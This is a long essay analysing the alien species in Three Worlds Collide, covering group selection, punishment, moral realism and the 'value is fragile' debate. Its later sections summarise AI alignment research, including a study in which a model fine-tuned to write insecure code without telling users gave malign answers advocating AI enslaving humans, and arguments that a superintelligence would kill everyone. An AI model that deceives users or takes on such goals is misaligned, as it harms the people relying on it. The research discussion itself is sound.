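The Confessor tells Akon that each species asks its own question. This matters only if evolution can produce an intelligent species whose question is as different from ours as the Babyeaters'. Many philosophers doubt that it can, or at least that the difference would survive careful thought. They hold some version of moral convergence, the claim that sufficiently informed and rational minds would come to agree on morality, whatever their origins. Yudkowsky gave both alien species an evolutionary history to explain why they differ from humans, and his readers soon began criticizing the one he gave the Babyeaters.

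### How eating children came to mean "good"

In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the Xenopsychologist infers how the Babyeaters evolved. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of young in a season, as many fish do, and learned to farm crystal when they were only about as clever as chimpanzees. The adults formed tribes to guard their territory and kept their young in pens to feed them, but could never grow enough crystal for them all.

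Each parent did best by putting as many young as possible into the pen, because more of its own were then likely to survive. But the tribe raised more young in total if the adults killed most of them early, since the rest then got more food and attention. Each parent therefore gained if its own young were spared while the others' were winnowed. The tribes responded by punishing cheats. If a parent hid a child, or even went easy on its own young during the winnowing, the others treated it as human tribes treat traitors.

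The Babyeaters gradually evolved emotions that made them enforce the winnowing, which the Xenopsychologist calls their first great group norm. As their societies became more complicated, they acquired honour, friendship and concern for the tribe, which their brains built on the emotions they already had about infanticide. Something similar may have happened in humans. The psychologist Paul Rozin has argued that people's disgust at immoral behaviour grew out of a much older disgust at spoiled food. If a species' oldest strong social feelings were about eating its young, its word for "good" could well have come from those feelings.

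One reader found the result too familiar, because humans also admire individuals who sacrifice themselves for the group. Another replied that the Babyeaters eat their children because they think it is good, not for the sake of the group. The benefit to their ancestors' tribes only explains how they came to think so. Similarly, few human parents love their children in order to spread their genes.

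### Why animals rarely evolve restraint

The Xenopsychologist's explanation relies on group selection, in which a trait that puts individuals at a disadvantage spreads because groups with it do better than groups without it. Peter Turchin, who studies how human societies evolve, traces the idea to Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). Its best-known later advocate was the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who thought that animals reproduced less than they could so that their group would not outgrow its food supply. Most biologists eventually rejected this. In *On the False Allure of Group Selection*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2023) calls clearing away such ideas the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin.

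Yudkowsky agreed that Wynne-Edwards was wrong and had explained why in 2007, in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. If some foxes have fewer cubs, more rabbits survive, but the foxes that breed freely eat those rabbits too and raise more cubs, so restraint dies out. Restraint can spread only if its benefits go mainly to other foxes that also show it. This requires C/B to be less than F<sub>ST</sub>, where C is the reproduction a fox gives up, B is the reproduction its neighbours gain, and F<sub>ST</sub> measures how closely related neighbours are on average. If a fox gives up one cub and its neighbours gain five, C/B is 0.2, so those neighbours would have to be almost as closely related to it as half-siblings, whose relatedness is 0.25.

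Yudkowsky also described a simulation in which altruism reduces an individual's fitness by 3 per cent and a group of pure altruists does twice as well as a group of pure egoists. Altruists and egoists coexist when groups have 25 members and migrants from other groups replace 20 per cent of those who die. If the groups have 50 members, or if altruism reduces fitness by 6 per cent, the egoists take over completely. If it reduces fitness by more than 10 per cent, altruism survives only in groups of about five.

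The Babyeaters' restraint is a far larger sacrifice than that. Perhaps one child in a hundred survives, so a parent that managed to hide one more would double the number it raised. By Yudkowsky's figures, competition between tribes could not have sustained this sacrifice on its own.

Yudkowsky already knew of an experiment in which selection between groups led to cannibalism. The biologist Michael J. Wade repeatedly selected insect populations with few adults, to see whether group selection would work under extreme enough conditions. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to have fewer offspring, as Wynne-Edwards might have expected. Yudkowsky mentioned this result when readers questioned the Babyeaters' biology. But Wade's insects ate other insects' young and so lost none of their own, whereas the Babyeaters must eat their own young.

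### What punishment adds

Punishment can make the sacrifice worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an obedient parent raises one child and a parent that hides a second child raises two, unless the tribe catches it and kills the whole family. If the tribe catches three cheats in four, a cheat raises half a child on average, compared with the obedient parent's one. Parents then don't need to be altruists to take part in the winnowing, because refusing would leave them with fewer children.

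The same reasoning works for almost any rule, a point Boyd and Richerson made in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. If people punish both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish them, everyone does best by obeying, whether the rule is useful, pointless or harmful. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues, 2022) gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of practices that punishment can maintain.

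Espín and colleagues also tested whether people from different cultures punish for different reasons. In their experiment, 320 people in southern Spain, both *Gitanos* (Spanish Romani people) and non-Gitanos, played a game in groups of four. Each player had €10 and could put some of it into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A player who put in €1 got back only 50 cents, though the group gained. Players could then spend €1 to take €3 from someone else. In all-Gitano groups, players did not punish low contributors, but in mixed groups both Gitanos and non-Gitanos harshly punished Gitanos who contributed little. The researchers concluded that the Gitanos punished to protect their ethnic identity and the non-Gitanos to protect a norm of universal cooperation. This was one game in five small towns, but it suggests that even the motive for punishing depends on what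 a group cares about.

But punishing is a burden, which gives everyone a reason to leave it to others. The Babyeaters deal with this by punishing the lenient as well, and when the humans held their fire, the Babyeaters may even have concluded that humans eat babies. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that this only moves the problem up a level, since someone has to punish those who fail to punish the lenient. They argue that each level leaves fewer offenders to punish, so people gain less and less by shirking, and a slight tendency to copy the majority can outweigh that gain.

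Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, found another reason why punishers might survive. Someone who cooperates always gives something up, while someone who punishes loses only when there is somebody to punish. Once nearly everyone cooperates, punishers are hardly worse off than others, so fairly weak competition between groups is enough to keep them around. Punishers can also lose less by acting together. A blog post in Scientific American describes a later model by Boyd in which each of n punishers loses k divided by n<sup>a</sup>, where k is what a lone punisher would lose and a is greater than 1. If a is 2, ten punishers each lose a hundredth of k.

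The Babyeaters also had intense competition between groups. Yudkowsky told readers that their tribes exterminated one another, and that the victors had no reason to spare half of the losers because the species does not have two sexes. Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, likewise suggest that humans could have evolved a taste for costly punishment if groups died out often enough. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that group selection is not necessary. In their simulations, individuals punish only some of the time, and the people they punish behave better afterwards, so punishing benefits the punisher overall. If they are right, the Babyeaters' morality could have evolved with less killing between tribes than Yudkowsky described.

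### What parents eat on Earth

Many animals eat some of their own young, which biologists call filial cannibalism. Male fish that guard eggs often eat a few of them, and sometimes the whole clutch. Burying beetles come closest to the Babyeaters. They raise their larvae on a small animal's carcass and often lay more eggs than it can feed. The parents then eat some of the newly hatched larvae, leaving about as many as the carcass can support. Birds do something similar, known as brood reduction. The ornithologist David Lack proposed in the 1940s that many birds lay an extra egg in case food is plentiful and let the smallest chick starve if it is not.

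Group selection isn't needed to explain how any of these animals behave. The beetle eats some of its larvae because more of its offspring then grow up, so no tribe has to force it. Most of the victims are eggs or newly hatched larvae, with nothing like the minds of the children in the story. When real animals raise their young together, the adults often kill one another's offspring. Female acorn woodpeckers that share a nest destroy each other's eggs until all the females are laying at about the same time.

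The best real example of animals enforcing a rule about offspring comes from social insects. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, so nearly all of a hive's sons come from the queen. A reader named Carl argued that ants in a colony don't need complicated punishments because they are usually sisters, whose interests nearly coincide. Yudkowsky replied that worker ants do sometimes cheat and are policed by other ants, and that Babyeaters as clever as chimpanzees could plausibly do the same. But a tribe of unrelated adults would need much more policing than a nest of sisters, and the Babyeaters began systematically punishing on behalf of third parties when they were about as clever as chimpanzees. Research on other animals gives this part of the story little support. *Human and nonhuman norms*, a 2024 paper, reports that some researchers doubt whether animals ever punish on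 behalf of a third party, and that researchers also disagree about how often humans do so outside economic games.

Other readers thought the winnowing would have selected for a different kind of creature. One asked why the babies didn't eat each other, since each would be safer with fewer rivals. A contributor to TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / Three Worlds Collide* made a similar objection. The adults chase their young around a pen and eat the slow ones, so the survivors should be those best at tripping up the others, and the species should have become treacherous long before any adult could enforce loyalty. Another objection on that page is that animals with hundreds of young rarely become attached to each one, so killing the surplus would be no great sacrifice. The story has an answer to this objection, but not to the one about treachery. The ancestors had already begun to feed their young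 and keep them in pens, and the winnowing allowed each survivor more attention, so parents had more and more reason to care about each child.

### Would a better rule have replaced it?

Carl made the most damaging objection. He imagined a tribe whose members put 90 per cent of their effort into reproduction and 10 per cent into feeding the pen, so that they produce 5,000 young and can feed 30. If a few members started to punish anyone who did not grow enough food, the tribe would shift effort from producing children who would soon die to growing food, and more children would grow up. That tribe would outnumber its neighbours and exterminate them. The Babyeaters already had everything this required, including enforcement and war, so Carl thought that they should have ended up policing farm work and eating far fewer children.

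Yudkowsky replied that infants might take few resources to produce and need many only later, when they start growing quickly. The Babyeaters eat theirs just before that point, so having fewer would save little. He also argued that a parent who started to punish others for poor farming might look like a traitor to everyone else, and that evolution often fails to produce improvements that seem simple. Carl doubted the first point, since the children in the holograms were already big enough to see and chase. On the last point, he agreed that biology didn't rule out the Babyeaters, and said they would only be surprising.

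Yudkowsky had admitted earlier in the exchange that he needed aliens who ate babies, so he "wrote the bottom line first" and worked out an explanation afterwards. He had accused the group selectionists of the same mistake in 2007. It matters less in fiction, but it means the Babyeaters can show only that their history is possible. Research on punishment supports a similar conclusion. Punishment can keep a costly rule in place, but groups with better rules tend to replace groups with worse ones. A species that evolved like the Babyeaters would probably have developed a less wasteful custom, though harmful customs such as female genital cutting can last for a very long time.

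Carl did not think this made the universe any friendlier. He suspected that evolution could produce moralities at least as abhorrent in many other ways, perhaps in most civilisations. He objected to the Babyeaters because he thought a more likely species would have made a better warning, and he wanted Yudkowsky to start from something common on Earth and change it slightly.

### The Superhappies' chemistry

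The Superhappies are arguably closer to what Carl wanted, because the Confessor says humans nearly became like them. Their evolution starts from one difference in chemistry. Humans store inherited information in DNA and memories in connections between neurons, while the Superhappies use a single system for both. The Engineer thinks this is the more obvious way for evolution to do it, since a body that already has one way of storing information has little need for a second.

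When two Superhappies have sex, they exchange thoughts as well as genes. The Xenopsychologist thinks sex was probably their only means of communication since before they became intelligent. The Master of Fandom adds that they would have developed emotions around it that humans lack, which is why the first Superhappy spokesman thinks human love is an imitation. Superhappies can also pass on skills this way. The Xenopsychologist suspects that every one of them carries the knowledge of the species' greatest scientists, and that they went from their equivalent of Galileo to the present in about thirty years.

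Their morality follows naturally from this. If other people's experiences enter your mind, you feel both their pain and their pleasure. Feeling only the pleasure would require an extra mechanism, which the Superhappies never added. They also do not joke, tell stories or feign modesty, because they do not say things they disbelieve. Humans may value these things partly because they cannot see into each other's minds.

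The chemistry is stranger than the Engineer makes it sound. In 2018 David Glanzman's laboratory reported that RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks made untrained slugs react more like trained ones, though other neuroscientists doubted that this amounted to transferring a memory. Bacteria can pass DNA to each other through direct contact. Some of this DNA carries useful abilities, such as antibiotic resistance, but some is parasitic and spreads at the expense of its hosts. An animal that let its partner write directly into its brain would be easy to exploit, and the story never explains how the Superhappies' ancestors avoided this, though it does show the Babyeaters using punishment to control cheats.

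### Darwin's bees and Street's dilemma

The general point, that intelligent species could evolve moralities unlike ours, doesn't depend on either species being likely. Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it became intelligent enough, though not necessarily one like ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

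The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied in 1872 that a superior bee would surely aspire to "a milder solution of the population question". He thought intelligence would not only supply reasons for the instinct but eventually correct it. Darwin was unconvinced, and pointed out that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls.

The Babyeaters are bees of the superior kind. They understand evolution and can alter their bodies to bear one child at a time, but they have rejected this milder solution. Yudkowsky had a reason to make them refuse. Learning that a value evolved because of hunger is a reason to drop it only if you cared about the hunger. People who learn that parental love evolved because it spreads genes don't usually love their children any less, even if they use contraception.

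Sharon Street turned this line of thought into an argument against moral realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Her premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. If people had evolved more like lions, for example, a male might feel that circumstances called on him to kill offspring that were not his, and their mother might not hold it against him. Street then asks moral realists how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe in.

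Realists could say that evolution's influence on our values had no relation to the moral truth. It would then be an extraordinary coincidence if our values were correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course. Reflection can't easily fix the problem, because we can criticise one value only by relying on others, and evolution shaped those too.

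Alternatively, realists could say that evolution led us towards the truth, because ancestors who recognised moral truths had more descendants. Street thinks this is a poor scientific hypothesis. We can explain why parents value their children by saying that those who cared for them had more surviving descendants, and adding that children really do matter explains nothing further. Likewise, if the Babyeaters asked why they believed in the winnowing, they would have to mention crystal shortages, pens and traitors, but would not need to say that the winnowing was good.

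### The case for convergence

Any social species, whatever its biology, must deal with cheats, share what it gathers, and settle quarrels without constant fighting. The mathematics of the Prisoner's Dilemma is the same for crystalline aliens as for apes. We might therefore expect intelligent species to arrive at similar rules, just as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes.

Human societies seem to share some basic moral values. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse examined ethnographic records from 60 societies chosen to represent the world's cultures. They looked for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. In 3,460 paragraphs they found 962 cases where the record showed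 whether people considered such behaviour good or bad, and in 961 of them people considered it good. The exception came from the Chuuk islands of Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly because it showed that he feared no one. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, and they appeared in every region of the world.

This is strong evidence that humans agree about cooperation, at least on the behaviours the researchers looked for. But all 60 societies belong to one species, and the Babyeaters would agree with most of the list. They value courage and loyalty to the group, and they return favours. They differ on helping family because they are so committed to helping the group. The winnowing began as the solution to a cooperation problem. So a species can have a morality of cooperation and still do something that horrifies every human society, because what cooperation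 requires depends on how the species breeds and what it eats.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He wrote that if we had strong reason to think people would still disagree deeply under these conditions, it would be hard to maintain that we can recognise moral truths. Humans have never come close to these conditions, so he could fairly say that their existing disagreements prove very little.

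Babyeaters become enthusiastic about the winnowing only at maturity, so Parfit could call that instinct a distorting influence, like a drug that takes effect at a certain age. But human parents' devotion to their babies also depends partly on hormones, and few people would call it a distortion. To decide which of the two instincts distorts a parent's judgment, we would already need to know which parents are right. Parfit also requires that everyone use the same concepts, so he could set the Babyeaters aside completely if the Confessor is right about what their words mean. His convergence claim would survive, but Akon could not use it to judge whether the three crews could ever agree.

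Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason*, accept much of Street's argument but try to use it to support realism. They agree that evolution explains why people believe they should put themselves, their families and their groups first, and think this is a reason to distrust that belief. But they defend a principle they take from Sidgwick, that from the point of view of the universe one individual's good matters no more than any other's. Natural selection should have weeded out anyone who cared as much about strangers as about their own children, they argue, so it cannot explain why people accept this principle. They think people accept it because they can reason. Reasoning evolved because it helped people survive, but it also lets them work out truths that never helped anyone survive, such as those of advanced physics.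 De Lazari-Radek and Singer add that careful thinkers in very different traditions have independently arrived at similar principles.

This argument is strong when applied to the Babyeaters. A Babyeater philosopher who accepted it would have to admit that evolution fully explains her belief in the winnowing, and stop trusting that belief. She would be left with the thought that each individual's good matters equally, including that of the ninety-nine children in the pen. She might then start to see the winnowing as the Lady Sensory does.

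Guy Kahane (2014) argued in *Evolution and Impartiality* that this goes too far. Evolution explains the belief that suffering is bad as easily as the belief that one's own children come first, because animals that did not mind injury were less likely to survive. If evolutionary explanations discredit partiality, they also discredit the badness of pain, and then we don't know what good to distribute impartially. If we can defend our belief about pain, perhaps by saying that anyone who has felt it knows it is bad, we may be able to defend other beliefs in the same way. De Lazari-Radek and Singer favour the view that pleasure and pain are what matter, but that view needs a separate argument.

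The Babyeaters illustrate the gap that Kahane found. They may already be impartial in their own way, since they wrote their treatise in good will, to persuade strangers from another star of what they see as the central truth of life. The Superhappies also care about everyone, including other species' children. Both species seem benevolent, but they disagree with humans about what would be good for those they want to help, and equal concern for everyone does not settle that disagreement.

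Akon makes a similar complaint to the Confessor. He had assumed that intelligent neighbours with the right capacities would be tolerable. All three species feel empathy and have a sense of fairness, and the Babyeaters even have art and stories. The Babyeaters also gave up war among themselves after they took to science, though in their last war the believers in science killed everybody else. "Shouldn't that be enough?" Akon asks. He concludes that what the species share only lets them be horrible by one another's standards. Without empathy, the Superhappies would not have been bothered by what happened to the Babyeaters' children, or by a human child with a broken finger.

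## Does the story show that human values are fragile?

On 29 January 2009, the day before the story began to appear, Yudkowsky published the essay *Value is Fragile*. It mainly claims that the future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless whatever steers it has inherited human morality faithfully and in detail. He said that no other single statement relied on more of his writing for Overcoming Bias. The two civilisations in the story had inherited nothing from human morals, but many readers found one of them rather attractive.

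### One missing value

Yudkowsky was arguing with people who are content not to steer the future, to whom a galaxy full of beings with strange goals sounds fine and insisting on human values sounds bigoted. He replied that he would also welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he could never share, but that we would only get one if things went right. If nothing in control of the future cared about what humans care about, he expected the future to be dull. His usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns all the matter it can reach into them.

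He thinks a mind could be much more like ours than that and still produce a worthless future. He imagines one with nearly every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It works out the best experience it can have and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has no friends. Yudkowsky also imagines a machine that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys the discoveries, though he wasn't sure such a machine is possible. He claimed that leaving out any one of several human values would make the future worthless, but not that this is true of every human value.

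A clever mind would not notice that it was wasting the universe by replaying the same moment unless it had some standard by which that counted as waste, and we left that standard out. If we expect it to notice anyway, we make the same mistake the Pebblesorters make about their own machines.

A better objection is that boredom is useful, so any successful mind should have it. Someone new to a town, for example, does well to try several restaurants before settling on a favourite. Yudkowsky agrees that efficient minds explore, but says that a mind that only wants a good dinner will stop once another search isn't worth the trouble. Humans still want something new at that point, and he thinks this is a peculiarity that evolution happened to give us. One reader disagreed, pointing out that coast guards and fruit flies use similar search patterns because those patterns are mathematically the best.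 This is a good reason to expect any capable mind to explore while it is looking for something, but it isn't evidence about what the mind will do after finding it.

### Complex, contingent and fragile

People who cite the essay often conflate three claims. The first is that human values are complex, meaning that they have many parts and cannot be reduced to one simple principle. The second is that they are contingent, meaning that other intelligent minds need not share them. The third is that they are fragile, meaning that a future shaped by values missing even one important part of ours could lose nearly all its worth.

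Values can have any of these properties without the others. The Pebblesorters' values are contingent, since humans don't share them, but simple enough to describe in one word, "prime". A stew with twenty ingredients is complex but not fragile, since it may taste nearly as good without the thyme. A phone number is fragile, because if you get one digit wrong you reach a stranger.

Suppose a good future has ten parts, each worth 10. If the parts add up, losing one leaves 90 out of 100, but if they multiply, reducing one to zero leaves nothing. Yudkowsky's position is somewhere in between, since he thinks some losses would ruin the future and others would not. He wrote in *In Praise of Boredom*, another essay from early 2009, that if he had to make a short list of qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value, the top three would be sympathy, boredom and consciousness.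 He called making such a list a fool's errand, but added that if aliens independently evolved just these few things, "we might even want to be friends".

This suggests a rough formula, though Yudkowsky doesn't give one:

W = S × B × C × (a + j + f + …)

W is the worth of a future. S, B and C stand for sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and each runs from 0 to 1. The letters in brackets stand for everything else people value, such as art, jokes and fiction. W shrinks somewhat if a future has no jokes, but falls to zero if it has no consciousness.

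### What the aliens are missing

The story can't show whether human values are contingent, because Yudkowsky assumed they were when he invented the aliens. It is better at illustrating their complexity. The Lady 3rd's summary of human preferences has only three items. Akon can't fault any of them, but he does not want the life she derives from them. Something is missing from her summary, and neither he nor the Confessor can say exactly what. If our values are complex, we should expect the same problem whenever somebody tries to write them down.

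The story is harder to reconcile with the claim that human values are fragile. The Superhappies have no jokes, fiction or pain, but their civilisation is not dull. They come to the nova out of curiosity, fall in love with the first strangers they meet, and offer a bargain under which they would change too. Akon expects humans who accept it to keep their stories and their love. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an essay on a fan-run wiki, argues that this undermines Yudkowsky's point. It says people recoil from a life of pure stimulation, like that of a rat pressing a pedal wired to its brain, because they also want to have friends, create things and make discoveries, all of which the Superhappies do. It concludes that the choice is between Socrates dissatisfied and Archimedes satisfied, and that it is hard to see why anyone should prefer to be Socrates.

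Another reader objected more generally that *Value is Fragile* flatly contradicts the story. Neither species has inherited anything from human morals, yet the crew care desperately about what happens to the children, in a way humans do not care about heaps of pebbles.

Defenders of the essay can reply that Yudkowsky made the Superhappies resemble us in the ways that matter most. They are conscious, they seek out new things, and they are sympathetic to excess. He had just said these qualities would make aliens worth befriending. In the formula above, the Superhappies score close to 1 on all three multipliers and lose only some of what is in the brackets. On this reading, the story fits *In Praise of Boredom* very well and conflicts only with the sweeping sentence about any future that does not inherit human morals.

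Yudkowsky did not believe that sentence about every kind of alien. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the discussion that followed the essay, he gave rough odds that an evolved alien species would share certain human traits. He rated the probability of something like pleasure and pain as high, because reinforcement evolves easily, a human-like boredom as medium, and a sense of humour as low. The Superhappies match these odds closely. For a paperclip-making machine that humans had carelessly built or that had grown out of self-improving code, he rated pleasure and pain as medium and the other two as low.

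He gave these odds after Robin Hanson, the economist with whom he wrote Overcoming Bias, said that he had read all the supporting posts and still disagreed. Hanson asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that we judge evolution's path to be fortunate by using the values it gave us. That is true, but it doesn't settle how often other paths lead to outcomes we would also like. By his own odds, evolution should fairly often produce creatures whose lives we would think worth living. To allow for this, the reader who noticed the contradiction suggested changing the essay's claim to say that an AI's goals should look more arbitrary to us than those of biological aliens, which were at least shaped by natural selection.

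The Babyeaters fit the essay better than the Superhappies do. They have friendship, honour, art, stories and empathy, and most of their values match ours, yet one difference is enough to make some of the crew consider wiping them out. But Yudkowsky described a slightly different kind of fragility, in which the damaged futures are empty, whereas the Babyeaters' future is full of minds that matter, most of whom die screaming. The Lady Sensory weeps for the children because she cares about their welfare, and she could do so even if she shared no values with their parents. A future could therefore lack our values and still contain a great deal that we care about, for good or ill.

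One reply to all of this is that fiction is not evidence and should not change our minds at all. That is right about contingency, which is a claim about what minds exist, because inventing a species doesn't make the claim any more likely. But fragility is partly a claim about how humans would rate certain futures, and we can learn something about that by describing one and seeing how people react. If readers think the Superhappies' civilisation would be a fine legacy, any account of human values has to explain that judgement.

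Two participants in the same discussion disagreed about a future in which humans die out and intelligent octopuses build a civilisation with art, music and science. One said that this future would contain nothing of value, because no humans would be there to value it. He judged any future by whether he could live in it and would enjoy it. The other said that if a switch decided whether the octopuses would ever arise, he would go to some trouble to set it in their favour. He could see why someone might care only about humanity's descendants, but he did not think he could argue anyone into or out of that view.

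### From aliens to machines

Yudkowsky wrote the essay mainly because he expected humans to build machines that would control the future. If value is fragile, programmers who forget one important thing could lose everything. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questioned this in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). She thought that the standard examples all involve somebody leaving an item off a list. Forgetting consciousness is like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. But engineers no longer make pictures of faces by listing their features. They train a program on photographs, and although its model of a face is slightly off, the pictures usually look very much like faces. A machine that learned our values from examples might make similarly small mistakes.

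She also noticed that the argument assumes a machine that takes over suddenly and keeps its first set of values forever. If AI gains influence gradually, people can go on correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. A reader had made a related point in 2009, that a dull universe would require one agent with an overwhelming advantage over everyone else, since competitors would otherwise keep interfering with it.

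Grace's critics mostly attacked the comparison with faces. One said that being "slightly off" depends on how we measure distance, and that two futures that look nearly the same to a machine might look completely different to us. There is some evidence for this in image recognition. A program can be very good at telling whether a photograph shows a cat, but if we adjust an image to excite one of the program's artificial neurons as strongly as possible, we often get meaningless noise. A machine that reshapes the world would be producing the best possible example, which is a different task from recognising good ones.

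We can see why this matters with a little mathematics. Near the best possible outcome, the value we lose by missing it is roughly

½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

Here each d measures how far the actual outcome is from the best one in some respect, and the λ beside it measures how much we care about that respect. Small misses matter very little, even in the respects we care about most, while a miss ten times as large is a hundred times as bad. So a slightly wrong goal does little harm if it leads to a slightly wrong world. Yudkowsky worries that it won't, because a powerful optimiser will push anything its goal leaves out to whatever extreme helps it get slightly more of what its goal includes. In *Fantasia*, for example, Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom has the sensible goal of filling a cauldron, and it floods the room.

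Grace's argument therefore works well for machines with modest aims, or ones that people can still correct, and badly for a machine that pursues a single goal as hard as it can. How fragile human values are depends on what is acting on the imperfect copy as well as on the values themselves.

### What language models know

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, reopened the argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), after OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model that learned to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. He said that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had for years treated it as hard to specify a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. In one of Yudkowsky's old essays, a man wishes for his mother to get out of a burning building, and a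 genie grants the wish by throwing her out. Soares used the *Fantasia* broom in a 2017 talk and called it fairly realistic.

GPT-4 doesn't make mistakes like these. It usually does what people mean and usually gives sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett concluded that we can more or less obtain the function by asking the model, and he offered to bet that later models would be as reliable as humans. He thought this showed more than that an AI understands human values, since an AI could understand them and lie about them or say nothing. He was not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had ever thought a superintelligence would fail to understand them.

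Soares answered that he had not been surprised. In about 2021, when people at an AI company suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions, he had predicted that the models would find these no harder than other questions. He thought the hard part was finding something that would still be good if a very powerful machine maximised it, not working out what to do when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Another participant thought that Barnett used "human values" to mean what people say when you ask them, while MIRI used it to mean what people would conclude after learning much more and thinking for much longer, which is close to Yudkowsky's account of "right".

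Barnett had anticipated this. The man in the burning-building story only wanted his mother safe and unhurt, and Yudkowsky wrote there that a finite description would cover all the judgements the man's brain would make. Barnett seems to be right that MIRI once expected ordinary good sense to be harder to get into a machine. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good with language so early. But Barnett's point mainly concerns the complexity of human values. Language models show that a machine can learn values with a great many parts without anyone listing them. They do not yet show what would happen if something took a model's answers as its goal and pursued that goal without limit, which is the situation where Yudkowsky said value would break.

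In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also suggested, more boldly, that GPT-4's good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, as a person's would. He conceded it was logically possible that GPT-4 only predicts human morality without caring about it, but he found his own explanation simpler. He added that even if good behaviour does carry over, this would not guarantee that machines cleverer than humans would be easy to align.

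### What they seem to want

Yudkowsky and Soares rejected that optimism in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AIs instead of designing them, and that training a mind to behave in some way does not give it the goal its trainers intended. Natural selection trained our ancestors to eat energy-rich food, and their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners. If a superintelligence's goals were as loosely related to its training, they think it would use the Earth for something else, killing everyone. The argument relies more on contingency than on fragility. It doesn't depend on a near copy of human values being disastrous, because the danger it describes is that we won't get a near copy.

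Researchers have begun to test what goals language models do acquire. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that a single utility function explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They also found preferences nobody had intended, such as valuing lives in some countries several times as highly as lives in others. Other researchers have found that models' answers to questions about their values can change with the wording or format, so the answers may not reflect settled goals. Still, the unintended preferences are odd distortions of human values and look nothing like a desire for paperclips.

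*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, offers more directly relevant evidence. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics. When the researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of its answers were malign, and some recommended that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the model was instead trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class.

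Yudkowsky called this result possibly the best AI news of the year so far, though it could also be read as a case of fragility, because a narrow change ruined the model's values across the board. He had not expected it, and he thought it suggested that the model stored many good things together, from kindness to secure code, so that changing one changed the rest. If a model's values are linked this way, it is less likely to learn all of them except boredom. But it may be easier to reverse them all at once, which would be a different problem from the one he described in 2009.

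### Other people's values

One of the first readers of *Value is Fragile* thought the situation was worse than Yudkowsky had said. Human minds may occupy a small dot in the space of possible minds, but he thought they could vary a lot within it, so a future that preserved someone else's human values might still horrify him.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed this worry in a series of essays in 2024. He defined value as fragile between two agents if their values differ slightly even after each has reflected on them, and a future optimised very hard for one agent's values is nearly worthless by the other's. Both agents can be human. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They have the same kind of bodies and brains, and often the same friends and blogs. But in a passage quoted in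 AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, Carlsmith says that if we give each of them unlimited power, the classical utilitarian will seek bliss and the negative utilitarian nothingness.

If this is right, anyone who fears an AI with nearly human values should also fear most other humans. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses the same observation to reach a less alarming conclusion. People's values would probably differ no matter how long they reflected, so human values cover a region instead of a single point. A future run by an AI with values in that region would be no worse for you, on average, than one run by some other human.

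Both conclusions follow from the same premise, so the choice between them depends on how we feel about a stranger with unlimited power. Most people would not want to live under such a stranger, even a well-meaning one, but they aren't alarmed that billions of strangers with different values share the planet. Similarly, a Superhappy who loves us is frightening mainly because she has sixty-five thousand ships. This suggests that much of the danger comes from giving one set of values complete control and optimising for it without restraint.

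By Carlsmith's definition, an AI with slightly different values would have as much reason to dread a future run by humans as humans would have to dread one run by the AI. The Lady 3rd and Akon are in this position, though each sees something precious as well as something intolerable in the other's civilisation.

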